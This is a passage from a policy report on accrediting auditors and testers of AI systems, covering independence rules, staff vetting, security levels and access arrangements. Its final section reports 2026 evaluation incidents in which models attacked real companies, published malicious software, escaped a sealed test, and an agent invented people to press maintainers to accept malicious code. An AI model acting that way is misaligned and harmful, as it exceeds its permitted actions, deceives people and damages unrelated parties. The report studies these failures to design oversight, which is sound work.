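Standard contracts would fix the auditor's access, independence and duty to report, so that a developer could not shop for an auditor who would accept weaker terms. Cooling-off periods would require a gap between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. Where a long gap would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee of the developer do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. They concede that the lead auditor could then lead in name only while the recent employee does the real work. They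 suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit body whose standards need government approval. It could inspect auditors' work, for instance by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. To stop the industry from capturing it, the body would get its funding from several sources and have many board members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint and remove board members.

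The American board has a mixed record. It has exposed poor work but not ended it, and its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors who followed checklists mechanically and paid too little attention to detail.

Accreditation would come in tiers. People would first show basic competence in AI, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their accredited staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still take limited roles, which would help train newcomers. The tiers mostly measure skill, so an authority that adopted them would have to check applicants' financial ties separately.

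### How developers describe the relationship

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out its members' practices. It describes outside assessors as a complement to developers' own safety work, and has developers engage them at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

An assessor may check how a developer ran its own tests, apply different methods of its own, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The report calls for independent judgement and, where assessors use their own methods, the freedom to choose them. It mentions the need for sustainable funding for assessments but contains no rules on payment, shareholdings or cooling-off periods. This omission is more understandable because the report does not cover audits for regulatory compliance.

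Two of the Frontier Model Forum's positions conflict with the proposals of Brundage and colleagues. The Forum allows a developer's own staff to carry out some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests, but Brundage and colleagues think that internal auditors cannot provide credible assurance on their own. The Forum also lets developers combine the different kinds of help and has no rule against using one firm for all of them. A firm could then design a developer's internal tests and later confirm that they were sound, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron's systems.

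Developers have a better case for controlling when tests happen. They know when a model is stable enough to test, and a test of an early version may provide little information about the released one. But a developer that controls the timetable can leave too little time for a difficult test. The developer could propose the dates, as long as the assessor can object and record the objection in its published findings.

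### A checklist for financial ties

The checklist applies to both kinds of applicant. The percentages and periods are judgement calls, since no trial has compared different thresholds.

| Tie | What to ask for | Ordinary certifier | Frontier tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Developers' shares, votes and board seats, including any under negotiation | No stake held by a developer; notice before a sale | Same, and clients can recover their material before a sale closes |
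| Fees | Income from each client over three years | No client above 15% of income | Publish every share above 15%, with a plan to reduce it |
| Free support | Credits, computing and staff time from developers; large donors' stakes in developers | Count as fees | Count as fees and publish |
| Other services | Contracts between the applicant's whole group and each client | No consulting for a client | Same, including the design of a client's internal tests |
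| Staff | Shares in clients, past jobs and current job talks | No shares; two years between working for a client and assessing it | No shares or recent job for lead assessors; others declare theirs and do narrow tasks |
| Contract | The full terms, including who can delay or block publication | Standard terms; fee set in advance | Same, with a right to report obstruction to the authority |
| Accuracy | Consent to unannounced repeat checks | Second auditor re-examines a random sample of files | Second tester repeats the decisive tests on the developer's premises |

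The authority should check the applicant's answers, for example by asking each developer for a list of what it paid or gave the applicant and comparing the two. Small differences may be honest mistakes, but the applicant should explain a larger omission, such as a missing consulting contract.

### The shortage of qualified assessors

The main objection to such rules is that they would exclude the people who know most. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI. Many other experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one. An assessor with no ties and little skill may miss a dangerous capability that a conflicted expert would have found, and the developer will publish the clean result whether or not it is accurate.

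The objection is strong against low limits on fee income, long cooling-off periods and a ban on shares for all staff. Disclosure, fees fixed in advance and repeat checks do not disqualify anyone, and a firm banned from consulting for a client can still consult for others. The checklist therefore relaxes the first three rules for frontier testers but keeps them for ordinary certifiers, who can draw on a larger pool of experienced auditors.

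Better pay may also reduce the shortage. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, despite random assignment and surprise checks, because the fee covered the work. But those firms already existed, and training someone to test a frontier model takes years. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers extra training so they can take part in audits. They also suggest limited legal protection for auditors, since a small firm may refuse the riskiest work if a developer could sue it over an honest report.

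Until more assessors qualify, an authority will sometimes have to approve one that breaks one of its rules. It should publish the reason for each exception and set an end date, so that the exception doesn't remain in force after the shortage ends.

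## Vetting the people who assess

An assessor with a harmless owner and a wide range of clients can still employ someone who sells confidential files or softens a finding. Personnel vetting addresses that risk by confirming who a person is and looking for anything that might make them dishonest or easy to pressure. Neither the AI Act nor the standard for certifiers of AI management systems requires it for assessors' staff, and the Act requires security clearance only for certain officials. An authority that wants to vet assessors' staff has to borrow methods from defence, government computing and banking.

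### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it often misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | False names, forged papers | A stolen identity with genuine details | The assessor, as employer |
| Criminal record | Past convictions, such as fraud | Crimes that nobody prosecuted, records held abroad | The assessor, where the law allows |
| Financial record | Heavy debts, bankruptcy | Hidden income, foreign accounts | A credit agency, with the person's consent |
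| References and job history | Invented jobs, past dismissals | Anything a former employer fears to write | The assessor or the authority |
| Declaration of interests | Second jobs, shares, payments, relatives at a client | Whatever the person hides | The assessor or the authority |
| Government clearance | Links recorded in police and security service files | People with no file | A government, for a person with a sponsor |
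| Continuing checks | New debts, jobs and ties | A first offence without warning signs | The assessor, or a government for cleared staff |

Remote hiring has made identity checks harder. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers to resist phishing, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean impostor. He had used the identity of a real American with a clean record to pass several video interviews and a background check. Every other check in the table depends on the identity check, so an assessor should meet new staff and inspect their documents in person before it lets them see a client's material.

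Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to process data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. A European accreditation authority therefore cannot demand every auditor's police record unless legislators provide for this in the scheme's founding rules.

A civilian authority can still do a good deal of vetting without a government's help. Defense One's *CMMC board to begin background checks* (2020) reports that the private body that accredits American defence cybersecurity assessors arranged for the data company Dun & Bradstreet to run financial and ownership checks on applicants. An AI authority could buy similar checks from such a company.

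Clearance is harder to arrange because only a government can search its security service files, and it does so only when an approved organisation sponsors the person and confirms that the job needs clearance. A freelance tester cannot apply alone, and an accreditation body outside government would need a ministry to act as sponsor. The body should arrange that sponsorship before it requires clearance.

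Vetting also creates files that a spy would want. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A form that lists a tester's debts, relatives abroad and past mistakes would help a blackmailer. The accreditation authority should receive only the result and date of each check and leave the underlying file with whoever ran it.

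### The American scheme for cybersecurity assessors

The closest working model is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) created it to check how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. At Level 2, private firms certify contractors against 110 security requirements. Like AI assessors, these firms work for the clients they judge and learn their weaknesses, and their staff do not need access to classified material.

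A single non-profit accreditation body, the Cyber AB, approves the firms, and a Pentagon programme office oversees it. The rules for the accreditation body, the firms and the individual assessors are in Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The Cyber AB faces much the same checks as its applicants. eCFR's *Accreditation Body* requires its directors and its professional, accreditation and computer staff to each complete a Tier 3 background investigation. This mid-level federal check starts with Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and police record. It ends with a decision on whether the person is eligible for a sensitive post, but does not grant a clearance. The Cyber AB must also file SF 328, the form on foreign ownership, control or influence, for review by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).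 It loses its place in the scheme if the programme office finds its foreign ties disqualifying.

The Cyber AB's policies must also govern how people in the scheme behave:

- Its directors, employees and committee members disclose any actual, potential or perceived conflict of interest to the programme office in writing.
- Anyone who leaves one of those posts stays out of the scheme's activities for a year.
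- Nobody helps to assess an organisation that they advised on preparing for a CMMC assessment in the previous three years.
- Everyone in the scheme reports a conviction or guilty plea for fraud, theft, perjury or a similar offence within 30 days.
- The Cyber AB tells the department within 72 hours when it opens an investigation into misconduct.

eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* sets out conditions for firms in an order that an AI authority could copy. An applicant firm submits SF 328, DCSA reviews its foreign ties, and the programme office decides whether they disqualify it. The government tests the firm's own computer systems only if it passes this review, which avoids spending weeks testing a firm whose ownership disqualifies it. An approved firm must report any change in its SF 328 answers within 15 business days.

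Everyone at the firm who takes part in an assessment, including the quality reviewer, needs a Tier 3 investigation. Each team must have at least two certified assessors, and the quality reviewer may not be on the team. These team rules limit what a dishonest assessor can do alone, even if vetting missed them.

The eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* requires individual assessors to have three years' experience in cybersecurity and one in auditing, and team leaders to have considerably more. Assessors may handle assessment material only on equipment and services from their firm, must tell the firm immediately about any breach, and may not discuss a client with anyone outside that assessment. Their certificates last three years. The junior professionals who support them need the same Tier 3 background investigation as assessors, according to the eCFR.

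CMMC allows foreign assessors. A person who is not eligible for a Tier 3 investigation can instead meet an "equivalent" that the department determines. The Cyber AB (2026) reports that individuals and companies from 30 countries have joined the scheme. However, the regulation does not describe the equivalent, so foreign specialists cannot tell from it what evidence to provide. An AI authority that adopts this approach should publish what its equivalent requires.

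Some of CMMC's omissions would matter more for a frontier AI tester. Computer staff at the accreditation body need a Tier 3 investigation, but at the firms the requirement covers staff "participating in" the assessment process. On a narrow reading, this leaves out an administrator who runs a firm's servers and could read every client's file. The sections on firms and assessors also set no interval for repeating investigations.

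The scheme depends on the Pentagon, whose programme office sponsors both the ownership reviews and the Tier 3 investigations, according to the eCFR. The Cyber AB cannot order either by itself. A civilian AI authority that copied the rules without finding a similar sponsor would have only commercial checks like those the Cyber AB arranged in 2020.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's reason, "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The suspension is not evidence against vetting assessors, because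 the complaint concerned what contractors pay and the vetting rules stayed in the regulation.

But it shows the risk to a firm that pays to qualify for a market that a government then postpones. About 80% of the assessor firms are small businesses, and the Cyber AB points out that they cannot charge their costs back to the government because they have no defence contracts of their own. AI assessors face a similar risk, because the EU has already postponed the dates from which developers must use them.

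CMMC was also short of assessors before the suspension. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that about 100 assessors existed and that experts wanted thousands. The figure of 100 probably counts firms, since the Cyber AB claimed more than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors in August. Vetting may have contributed to the shortage, but so did a three-year pause in federal rulemaking, and neither source separates the two effects.

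### British clearances and European bank testers

The British government has three main levels of clearance. A Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) searches police and security service records. A Security Check (SC) adds a credit check. Developed Vetting (DV) adds a long interview, a review of the person's finances and conversations with people who know them. Below these levels, employers run a baseline check of identity, right to work, job history and unspent convictions. This check needs no sponsor.

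Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme called CHECK, which uses security clearance for work that resembles frontier AI testing. It approves companies to attack the computer systems of government departments and critical infrastructure to find weaknesses. Approval depends partly on named people. A company needs a team leader with a recognised qualification in this kind of testing, and its testers normally hold SC clearance. Tying approval to named people would suit frontier evaluators, whose skill often rests with a few individuals who could resign. But the British state is the main customer for CHECK, so it has an obvious reason to arrange clearances. It has less reason to do so for a company that tests a private developer's model.

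Banks in the EU manage without clearances. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the financial firms that regulators select to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years. Under Article 27, the testers must:

- be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and have proven expertise;
- hold certification from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework;
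- supply independent assurance or an audit report on how they manage the risks of a test, including the protection of the bank's confidential information;
- carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for red-team tests, includes guidance on buying them that covers references from earlier work and background checks on the testing team.

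DORA's requirement that testers be reputable is almost as open-ended as the AI Act's "suitable cybersecurity", since nobody can measure reputability. It works better than its wording suggests because the bank chooses the testers and will lose its own money if one of them is a thief. An AI developer has the same motive to keep thieves out, so an authority can rely partly on the developer's security team for that. But the developer has no such motive to reject a tester who will overlook its faults, so the authority must itself check for friendly ties between them.

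### How long clearance takes

United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting provider, aims to complete 85% of CTC and SC clearances within 25 days and 85% of DV clearances within 95 days. It began missing both targets in 2021. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), 72% of SC clearances in 2022–23 took longer than 25 days. The DV queue reached 14,600 cases in June 2022, about 9,900 more than UKSV would expect if it were meeting its targets.

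The service has since recovered, by its own account. In November 2025 Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that UKSV "continues to consistently meet its performance targets", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). Outsiders cannot check this in detail. When an MP asked in April 2026 for the longest waits, Jarvis declined to give them on national security grounds, as Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records. The Home Office does publish a figure for its own clearances, 75% of which take 38 calendar days or less, according to *How long will it take to process my security clearance application?*

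An authority that required SC should therefore allow an applicant at least six weeks, and one that required DV should allow four months or more. Finding a willing sponsor will be harder than finding the capacity to vet applicants. Frontier testers are a small profession and would add very little to the caseload of UKSV, which received an average of 164,700 CTC and SC cases a year from 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office.

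Clearance also becomes less reliable over time. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* describes it as a "snapshot" and says employers are expected to maintain confidence in cleared staff afterwards. An assessor that made no further checks could be relying on information that is years old.

Clearance itself also creates a link to the state. A government could remove a tester whose report embarrassed a ministry by withdrawing their clearance, and it may not have to explain its decision fully. An authority should accept clearance as one form of evidence and offer another route, as CMMC does. If several people at one assessor lose their clearances soon after an unwelcome finding, the authority should ask why.

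### What checks would have found about Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about its AI supercomputers to a personal account, according to trial evidence in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but left the theft convictions in place. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years' supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports.

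Pre-employment checks would probably have found nothing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding had lived in the United States since 2010, having moved there for a master's degree, and had worked for several Silicon Valley companies. The prosecution's public statements mention no false identity, earlier conviction or invented job. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that his first known upload was on 21 May 2022 and that emails offering him a senior post at a Chinese start-up arrived about three weeks later. On this evidence, the outside interest that might have worried an investigator did not exist when Google hired him.

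Checks during Ding's employment would have had more evidence to find. According to the indictment, he was in China for nearly five months from late October 2022 and met investors there on the start-up's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own Chinese AI company. A yearly declaration of outside work would have forced him to disclose this or lie, and a search of Chinese company records might have exposed the lie. In December 2023 he allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at a Google office while he was in China. Google might have caught that by comparing badge records with his login locations.

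None of these checks would have stopped the first upload, which came before the job offer. A technical limit on copying might have, though Ding allegedly evaded Google's leak-detection system by pasting files into a notes application and converting them to PDFs.

According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government during the theft, which he considered "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai only in late 2023, after the uploads. Vetting that looked only for foreign agents could easily have cleared an engineer who wanted to start his own company. An authority does not need a criminal court's standard of proof and can act on something simpler, such as an undisclosed second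 job with a competitor.

This is one case, and investigators caught the thief. Ding also worked for a developer, where colleagues saw him regularly. A freelance tester who spends six weeks with each client would give each one less chance to notice a change.

### What a nationality rule costs

The best argument for a ban on hiring Chinese citizens is that it would have kept Ding out of Google. But an AI rule that exempted American permanent residents, as the FCC's test of "foreign adversary control" does, would have stopped applying to him in 2021, when he became a permanent resident and before he took any files. A rule without the exemption would have covered him, but also many Chinese engineers who have not been accused of wrongdoing.

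Nationality requirements can also be unlawful. American immigration law bars most employers from preferring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A condition in a private accreditation scheme probably does not qualify, so an assessor that obeyed it could face a claim from a rejected candidate. EU member states may restrict the free movement of each other's citizens on security grounds only on the basis of the individual's own conduct. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, and its national security exception covers only proportionate measures.

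Britain's residence expectations are easier to defend. UKSV usually looks for about five years in the country for SC and ten for DV, because it needs enough history to examine. The test treats French and Chinese applicants alike, since it depends on how much the government can find out about them, but it still excludes a gifted researcher who arrived last year.

Excluding assessors by nationality would severely reduce the expertise available for frontier testing, because so few people do this work. If only ten people in the world can design a particular test for biological risk, excluding one for her nationality removes a tenth of them. The other nine may be busy or have worked for the developer.

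Clearances also pose practical problems for academics and small evaluators. A doctoral student who finds new ways round a model's safety controls usually has no sponsor for a clearance, and a small evaluator cannot easily pay someone to wait four months for one. CMMC offers some encouragement, because the Cyber AB reports that its mostly small firms have largely met the scheme's security requirements. But the Cyber AB has an interest in defending its programme. It concedes that some candidates failed, and it does not count firms that looked at the requirements and never applied.

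Authorities can reduce these losses by matching the depth of vetting to the level of access. At AL1, where a tester sees only a model's outputs, verified identity, references and a declaration of interests should usually suffice. That would let most academics take part. If the model is unreleased and has dangerous capabilities, the authority could ask for further checks.

### Vetting Applicants A and B

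Applicant A's most serious threat is a false pass for a friendly client, so the useful checks concern relationships. The authority should require the firm to:

- verify the identity, right to work, job history and references of every auditor, including freelancers;
- check for convictions for fraud or other dishonesty, where the law permits;
- collect a yearly declaration that asks directly about past clients, shares, second jobs and payments from any government;
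- compare each auditor's job history with the client list before assigning work.

Asking directly about government payments would close the gap in the present standard for freelancers with income from a foreign ministry. Requiring security clearance would be excessive, because it would add weeks and a search for a sponsor, and it would not show whether an auditor used to share an office with the client's chief executive.

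At Applicant B, the frontier tester, vetting all 40 staff in the same way would be slow and would collect intimate information about people who never work with a model. The authority should ask for a list of everyone who could access weights or change someone else's access rights. Suppose the list has 12 names, including two system administrators and a manager who approves accounts. CMMC's rule for firms might miss the administrators, but they should be at the top of this list.

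Those 12 should, where possible, have a government-sponsored check at about the level of SC or Tier 3, or DV if they could copy a whole model alone. A recent arrival who cannot qualify could provide police certificates from the countries they lived in before, a commercial financial check, and references that the authority confirms by phone. Until these are complete, the person could work on the model's outputs, or on its internals beside a cleared colleague. Everyone else at Applicant B could have the same checks as Applicant A's auditors.

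Vetting should also cover how people got their jobs. The threat model for Applicant B included a state fund that obtains a board seat and uses it to recommend an engineer. That engineer may be honest for years and pass every check. The authority could require a record of who proposed each of the 12. It could also bar directors appointed by the foreign shareholder from taking part in those hires.

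After hiring, Applicant B should ask the 12 to report new outside work, foreign business interests and long trips abroad as they arise, and repeat the financial and company-record searches every year. Somebody outside the engineering team should read the reports. When someone gives notice, Applicant B should close their access that day and review what they copied over the previous months, because Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

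## Securing the assessor's systems and the AI under test

An assessor with a harmless owner and honest staff can still lose a developer's secrets through a stolen password or a badly configured system. It can also lose control of the model it is testing. In 2026 several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, and at least two of those organisations did not notice. An accreditation authority therefore has to check that an assessor can protect the developer's material and prevent the model from harming others.

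### What each access level exposes

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make the term concrete. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to use both. The paper draws largely on published evaluation reports, so private arrangements may differ.

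An evaluator with AL1 access, which covers a model's answers, may also get versions from earlier in training, a version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, the model's unedited reasoning, and a way to turn off the filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who stole the login for an AL1 test could therefore use a more dangerous model than the public can.

At AL2 the evaluator can also control how the model picks its words and use the probabilities it sees to work out details of the model's size and architecture. AL3 adds a full view of the activations (the signals inside the model while it works), fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses, the developer's complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

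Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 feasible today because they expect existing safeguards to contain its risks. In the RUSI taskforce's paper, Hurel and colleagues worry more about fine-tuning because it is a form of write access, which they consider the riskiest kind. Both positions make sense if the developer keeps a separate copy of the model on its own servers for the evaluator to fine-tune, and then deletes that copy. A backdoor in the copy would never reach a customer. The copy may still have lost its safety training, so the account used to access it needs strong protection.

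The two papers also differ on whether AL3 includes the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues include them. Charnock and colleagues do not list a copy of the weights, and they point out that an evaluator can study a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An authority that approves an assessor for "AL3" should therefore also specify where the model must stay.

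### Matching security to the attacker

Access levels describe what an assessor sees but set no standard for protecting it. The best-known scale for that comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional criminals who look for easy targets.
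- SL3 stops organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4 stops most routine operations by the most capable states.
- SL5 could plausibly stop an operation to which one of those states gives top priority.

The report also identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular tests frontier models, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, is one of the report's authors.

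This scale gives an authority a standard that is easier to test than the AI Act's "suitable" security, because an applicant can show evidence that a professional criminal gang would fail to get in. The table suggests a minimum level for each kind of material. These levels are judgements, and the lower rows apply a scale designed for model weights to other secrets.

| What the assessor can reach | Suggested minimum |
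|---|---|
| A copy of a frontier model's weights | SL4, and never less than the developer's own level |
| A frontier model's internals, through the developer's environment | SL3 for the assessor's accounts and devices |
| An unreleased model's answers, or any model with its filters off | SL3 for accounts and transcripts |
| Training data or parameters of an ordinary high-risk system | SL2, or SL3 if the data identify many people |
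| Management documents | SL2, or SL1 if they contain nothing sensitive |

Few assessors could meet the requirement in the top row. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at a standard for the highest level, covers the data centres where companies develop frontier models. Applicant B, with its 40 staff, could not build such a data centre. If an authority required even SL4, most evaluators would have to work without a copy of the weights.

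Protecting the weights is also not enough at AL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model and lists 44 ways an intruder can attack them. Some of this know-how can leak through a short conversation or a screen that a visitor glimpses. An evaluator who reads several developers' internal reports could pass it on unintentionally. RAND calls the new scale descriptive rather than prescriptive, so an authority would have to decide which level an assessor needs.

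### RUSI's controls and who is responsible for them

Hurel and colleagues match the risks in their Access–Risk Matrix to technical, procedural and contractual controls. The table gives a selection.

| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Locked environments that allow no export | Session logs; rules for storing transcripts | Duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed test | Review of the evaluator's queries | Ban on collecting answers to train an imitation |
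| Jailbreak | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment | Time limits on testing | Rules for disclosing weaknesses |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Deadline for telling the developer about dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect data leaving | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys for logging in | Alerts for unusual account use | Security assessment before access begins |
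| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Checklists for ending access | Fixed end dates |

The developer alone is responsible for the technical controls and for the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. The developer and the evaluator share responsibility for the rest. No control belongs to the evaluator alone, which is awkward for an accreditation authority that usually has power only over the evaluator.

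When organisations share a duty, each may also assume that the other has done the work. The authority should require the parties to divide shared duties in writing. For example, the developer could decide which transcripts are sensitive, while the assessor encrypts them, limits who can open them and keeps a log that the authority can inspect.

Surprisingly, given the paper's emphasis on write access, its table of controls has no row for model manipulation. A developer can close much of this gap by letting evaluators change only a separate copy and by comparing a digital fingerprint of the main model before and after the test, since any change to the file would alter the fingerprint.

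Hurel and colleagues also leave out harm that the model causes by itself. They acknowledge that models can misbehave, but study only risks in which a person exploits access or makes a mistake. Their controls therefore help an assessor protect secrets, but help much less against an AI agent that attacks an unrelated party.

### Three ways to give an assessor access

An assessor can work at the developer's site, log in to a locked environment from its own office, or hold a copy of the system.

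| Arrangement | What the assessor can learn | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| At the developer's site | Whatever the developer's machines, documents and staff reveal | Notes, photographs and memories |
| Remote access to a locked environment | Whatever the interface permits, which can include activations | Answers, transcripts, logins and inferred details of the design |
| Copy held by the assessor | Everything in the copy, with no developer watching | The whole system, permanently |

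Working at the developer's site suits the most sensitive documents. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use routinely, such as reading rooms and escorts for visitors. But the developer owns the machines, so it can record the test questions, and it can choose which documents and staff the assessor sees. A month on site is also expensive for a small firm.

Remote access protects the weights because they never leave the developer's servers. The weak point is then the assessor's login, as METR found when thieves used its stolen key for three weeks. Temporary accounts that close automatically and keys that work only from approved devices limit the damage. The developer can still see the test questions unless the two sides use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even its operator cannot look into. In principle, an enclave can hide the weights from the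 assessor and the questions from the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before developers can rely on them at scale, and enclaves still need all parties online at the same time.

An assessor has the most freedom when it holds its own copy of the model. It can keep its questions secret, change the model as it likes, and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same version. But the developer has to trust the assessor's security completely. Meta, for example, could not recall the LLaMA weights after they spread from approved researchers to BitTorrent.

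For a closed frontier model, remote access should therefore be the default, with on-site visits for internal reports and interviews. An authority should approve an assessor to hold weights only if the test requires it. Models with public weights are an exception because anyone can already download them.

Ordinary assessors need the same choice. Applicant A's auditors could read a client's documents in the client's own system and take away only their notes, which would remove most of what a thief could get from their laptops. A notified body could examine a stadium's training images remotely and, if it needs the parameters, inspect them on the provider's premises.

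### Lessons from laboratories that test secure chips

The EU already approves laboratories that receive valuable secrets and try to break the products that depend on those secrets. Its EUCC scheme, which has applied since February 2025, certifies the cybersecurity of products such as the chips in bank cards and passports under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Every EUCC laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. For products that claim "high" assurance, the national cybersecurity certification authority must also authorise the laboratory, and it considers whether the laboratory can imitate a skilled attacker with ample resources.

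EUCC's supporting documents include minimum security requirements for the sites where companies develop and produce smart cards and similar devices, and evaluators check those sites. The equivalent document for the evaluators' laboratories concentrates on skills and equipment, and the laboratories' handling of clients' secrets depends largely on duties of confidentiality and secure storage. An authority that copied only the laboratory rules would therefore miss the stricter site rules that apply to chip makers.

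An AI accreditation authority could borrow from both sets of rules. It could require a further authorisation only for assessors that do the most sensitive work, so Applicant A would need only ordinary accreditation. It could also hold an assessor to the developer's own site rules when both hold the same secrets. If a developer stores weights in a guarded room with no outside connection, an assessor with a copy should store it the same way.

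However, chips are easier to guard than models. A laboratory can count its chip samples, lock them away and return them, whereas an insider can copy a model file and leave the original in place. A chip under test also cannot set up an email account or break into another company, so EUCC does not need containment rules.

### Tests in which models attacked real systems

Irregular builds exercises that measure how well a model can hack. In a typical exercise, the model must find secret information hidden on another machine in a made-up network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises.

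Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the exercises were simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models found real companies online and treated them as targets. In one exercise, models attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its records. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. In a third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. The models used well-known techniques and did not have to break out of any containment.

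Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents by the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, covering far more than its hacking tests, and found no other case as serious. Irregular had built the exercises in which all four incidents occurred.

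Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that the real companies were part of the simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed parts of the most worrying run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model, Mythos 5, still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

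The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

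Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. Most of the actions were part of a single long line of activity, however, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to see what they could do under realistic conditions. OpenAI's models had left a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. An authority that checked only whether internet access was off would have caught the problem in Irregular's exercises but missed the other two.

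All of this could happen with the lowest level of access. An assessor can give a model a hacking task with its filters off without seeing the model's internals, so an authority should base its containment rules on what the model can do during the test, whatever the assessor's access level.

### Who was responsible for which safeguard

| Safeguard | Tests with Irregular | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
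| Isolation from the internet | Irregular built the environment; neither company knew that the connection was open | AISI allowed access deliberately |
| Limits in the prompt | Anthropic's prompt did not restrict where the model could look | AISI gave no specific instruction against misusing internet access or deceiving people |
| Solvable task | Some runs could not reach their intended target | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
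| Developer's hacking filters | Off, as usual in such tests | Off, as usual |
| Live monitoring | None that stopped the runs | General network monitoring raised the alarm on the fourth day |

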